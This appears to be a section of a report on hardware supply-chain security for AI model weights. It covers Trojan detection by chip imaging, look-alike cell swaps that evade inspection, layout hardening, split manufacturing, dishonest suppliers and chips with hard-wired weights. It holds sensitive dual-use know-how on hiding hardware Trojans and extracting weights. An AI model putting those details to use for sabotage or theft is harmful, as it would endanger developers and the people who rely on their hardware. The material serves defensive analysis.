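The most direct check is to open a finished chip, photograph its gates and compare them with the design files. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tried this on four complete chips in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). They ground and etched away the silicon from the back until the lowest layer was visible, took thousands of pictures with an electron microscope, and had software check each cell. (A cell is a ready-made gate or other small block from the foundry's library.)

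According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the team could not add Trojans to existing chips, so one member altered the design files so that each chip differed from its files in ten places. The others then searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

| Chip generation | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Time at the microscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
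| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | about 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | about 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | about 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | about 36 hours |

The software found every cell that had been added where the drawings showed only filler. The three changes it missed were all cells that had been replaced by others. Some of the false alarms came from dust and debris. The number of false alarms is manageable, since a person can examine 360 suspicious cells in a day or so.

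Scaling the method to an AI accelerator would be much harder. The region examined on the 28 nm chip covered just under one square millimetre, while a large accelerator covers around 800. At the same rates, one microscope would need more than three years and the software would raise about 300,000 false alarms, before allowing for the smaller cells of current chips. A laboratory could use many microscopes or start with the blocks that handle keys, though a Trojan could be elsewhere.

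Inspection also destroys the chip, so inspectors can check only a sample. A sample is enough to find a change to the masks, because every chip printed from them contains it. But if a foundry altered only one chip in a hundred, a random sample of ten would miss the alteration about 90% of the time.

### Cells that look the same

The changes in the 2023 test were at random positions, whereas a real saboteur would choose replacements that are hard to see. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reexamined the same images to find such replacements. The clearest features in the images are vias, small vertical connectors that appear as bright dots. For each type of cell, the team combined up to 50 examples to remove noise and get a clean pattern of dots. They then compared the patterns of all cells with the same width but different functions.

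In the 28 nm library, five pairs of cells had identical patterns. The 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one pair each, and the 65 nm library had several near matches. Most of the matching cells had opposite functions, such as one that passes a signal on and one that flips it, or XOR and XNOR, the two gates that EPIC uses for its keys. Better microscopes would not help distinguish identical patterns, so the weakness lies in the library. Dorschel and colleagues expect it to get worse in newer generations, but they base that prediction on a single 28 nm library.

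To show what such a swap could do, they altered the layout of a small open-source processor. Swapping two cells at 28 nm, or three at 65 nm, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. On a chip that holds weights, a fault like that could let ordinary code read protected memory. The team did not manufacture the altered processor, and they admit that the fault would be noticed as soon as an ordinary program tried a forbidden operation. A Trojan that stayed hidden until triggered would need more changes.

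Designers can stop a saboteur from swapping a cell for its double by not using any of the nine cell types in the five matching pairs. On the 28 nm processor, this added only 0.013% to the area and 0.022% to the power. The new comparison method also found all forty of the original changes, with fewer false alarms on three of the four chips but more on the 65 nm chip.

Both studies assume the original design is clean. If a supplier of ready-made circuit blocks had put a Trojan in it, the chip would still match its drawings. Dorschel and colleagues also consider only saboteurs who swap cells from the standard library, so they leave out changes in doping like those in the 2013 attack on random number generators. Special imaging can sometimes reveal such changes, but it is expensive across a whole chip.

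A company that buys accelerators doesn't have the design files, so it has to rely on the chip's designer to make the comparison or persuade the designer to share them. *COVERT* (2026) tries a different approach for off-the-shelf hardware, setting off events inside the processor and looking for signs of a Trojan.

### Leaving no room for a Trojan

Designers can also try to make the layout so crowded that extra gates don't fit. Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues tested such defences in a contest described in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*. Four teams totalling 23 designers spent an estimated 3,240 hours protecting layouts for a 7 nm process, and three attackers spent about 1,080 hours trying to add Trojans to them. The defenders had to keep their chips fast enough and manufacturable, and neither side could use the filler cells that earlier studies had relied on. Even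 the best-protected layouts still had some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit.

The contest told both sides which registers held sensitive data, which saved the attackers some reverse engineering. The Trojans were also not designed to escape later testing, and Knechtel and colleagues acknowledge that tests might have exposed them. The results therefore concern how easily a foundry could fit a Trojan into a modern layout, and they are discouraging for anyone who hopes that a densely filled layout will keep Trojans out. *TroLLoc* (2024) combines this kind of layout hardening with logic locking, but *TAAL* had already described ways for a saboteur to get around logic locking.

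Split manufacturing instead limits what a saboteur knows about the chip. An advanced foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and a trusted factory with older equipment adds the upper layers. The first foundry sees the gates but not all the connections between them. Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri showed in 2013 that the foundry could often guess the missing connections, because design software tends to place connected gates close together. Their attack correctly recovered 96% of them on average.

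The same year, Imeson and colleagues proposed moving enough wires to the trusted factory that every gate looks the same as at least k − 1 others. With k = 8, a saboteur looking for one particular gate has at most a one in eight chance of picking it. This guarantee is clear, but moving more wires makes the chip larger and slower, and the protection fails if the saboteur can modify all eight gates. The trusted factory would also have to finish wafers that another company had started, with extremely precise alignment, which is difficult at the sizes used for AI chips.

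### Trusted factories and second suppliers

These defenses would be unnecessary if the foundry were trustworthy. The US Defense Department has accredited trusted foundries since 2004 and for years relied mainly on IBM for its most advanced chips. IBM handed its factories to GlobalFoundries in 2015, and three years later GlobalFoundries stopped developing 7 nm chips. A government can therefore trust a factory and still be unable to get a competitive AI accelerator from it. Accreditation also applies to the company, but Dorschel and colleagues point out that one employee with access to the layout files might be enough to swap a few cells, so even a trusted foundry would have to control its files and inspect samples.

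Buying from several suppliers sounds like a natural precaution, but whether it helps depends on how the buyer arranges the equipment. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. A developer that runs its model on accelerators from three suppliers gives the weights to all three, and the chance that at least one is compromised is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%.

If the developer instead sends its traffic through two encryption devices in a row, each from a different supplier and with its own key, an eavesdropper needs both to be compromised. The chance of that is 0.05², or 0.25%. So a second supplier makes secrecy worse when either device can leak the secret on its own, and better when both would have to be compromised.

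Independently made chips are also hard to find, because TSMC makes the leading accelerators for both NVIDIA and AMD. Using chips from different suppliers helps more against sabotage than against theft. A developer who runs the same calculation on two suppliers' chips would notice when one gave a wrong answer, including when the cause was a backdoor like the one Xu and colleagues planted. But a chip that leaks its key can still give correct answers, so this comparison would not reveal the leak.

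### Boards, firmware and machine-room equipment

The foundry is only one of the suppliers that could interfere with a machine that holds weights, and the others have different opportunities:

| Supplier | What a dishonest one could do | What the buyer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Leak or weaken keys, or switch off a protection | Samples against the design files, if the designer provides them |
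| Boards | Attach something to the wires between chips | The board against a known good one |
| Firmware | Add code that reads or exports data | Signatures and the fingerprints in attestation reports |
| Network, power and cooling equipment | Copy traffic or open a way into the building's network | What leaves the building, and by which route |

There is almost no public evidence of real tampering with chips. Researchers have built working Trojans into their own chips, but *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023) notes that nobody had reported one in the wild. The lack of reports is weak reassurance, because few buyers take chips apart, and an intelligence agency that found a Trojan might keep quiet about it. Any estimate of how often foundries tamper with chips is therefore a guess.

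In 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese spies had hidden tiny chips on server boards made for Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon all denied it, and nobody has publicly produced such a board. Even if the story was false, the attack is technically plausible, because the board carries the wires between processor and memory that researchers tapped in 2025.

Tampering with firmware and network equipment is better documented. In December 2015 the network company Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewall software that could let an attacker decrypt protected traffic. The code was in Juniper's official releases, so checking that the software came from Juniper would not have caught it. Attestation would not catch such code either if the vendor had approved the tampered version. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 described US intelligence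 staff intercepting network equipment on its way to customers and installing implants in it.

The closest precedent for a dishonest supplier of security hardware is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than a hundred governments. In 2020 *The Washington Post* and its partners reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned the company for decades and rigged its machines so the agencies could read the messages. Most of the governments kept buying, even though they had security services of their own.

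None of these cases involved AI weights. They suggest that a spy would probably begin by tampering with firmware or intercepting a delivery, since either is cheaper than altering a foundry's masks. A physical limit on outgoing data would slow the theft of a whole model no matter which supplier was dishonest.

### When the foundry receives the model

All of this assumes that the weights are loaded after the chip is made. Taalas, a Toronto company founded in 2023, builds them into the chip. The chip's circuits are specific to one model, which avoids moving the weights between memory and processor. The Next Platform (2026) quotes the company as saying that a single transistor can store a four-bit weight and multiply by it.

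According to CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026), Taalas's first test chip, HC1, is made on TSMC's 6 nm process and runs Llama 3.1 8B at nearly 17,000 tokens a second. Taalas said this was 73 times the speed of NVIDIA's H200, at a tenth of the power. A second chip is meant for models of about 20 billion weights. AMD agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon*, 2026) and plans to use its chips alongside AMD's own GPUs.

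This design brings back the original problem of logic locking, with a far more valuable secret. The foundry needs the weights to print the chip, so it receives the model without having to plant a Trojan. Beerel and colleagues list machine-learning models and data hard-coded in a chip among the things a malicious factory can extract. This doesn't matter for Llama, because Meta publishes its weights, but a company with a secret model would have to trust everyone who handles the layout and masks. Taalas needs two months to turn a new model into hardware, and during that time the foundry could have the model before any customer does.

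Encrypting the weights on such a chip would defeat its purpose, because its speed comes from multiplying by each weight where it is stored. Split manufacturing might be more promising. Only two of the chip's more than 100 layers change from one model to the next, so having a trusted factory make those two would in principle keep the weights from the main foundry. It is unclear whether any trusted factory could make them, and split manufacturing would not protect the weights from buyers of the finished chips.

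*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) proposes a similar chip and presents its hard-wired weights as protection against those buyers. An intermediate programmer with access to the machine can copy weights from an ordinary GPU in less than an hour, without special equipment. To copy hard-wired weights, a thief would have to strip the chip and photograph its layers, which the paper estimates would cost about $50,000. It concedes that extracting the weights by measuring the chip's power use might cost less, because fixed weights produce the same electrical pattern repeatedly.

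That expense might deter someone from copying a small specialised model that took $500,000 to train. But it is trivial next to the cost of a frontier model, and the thief has to pay it only once, since every chip of that design contains the same weights. The developer can't fix the leak by revoking a key or sending an update, because the weights stay readable in every chip already sold.
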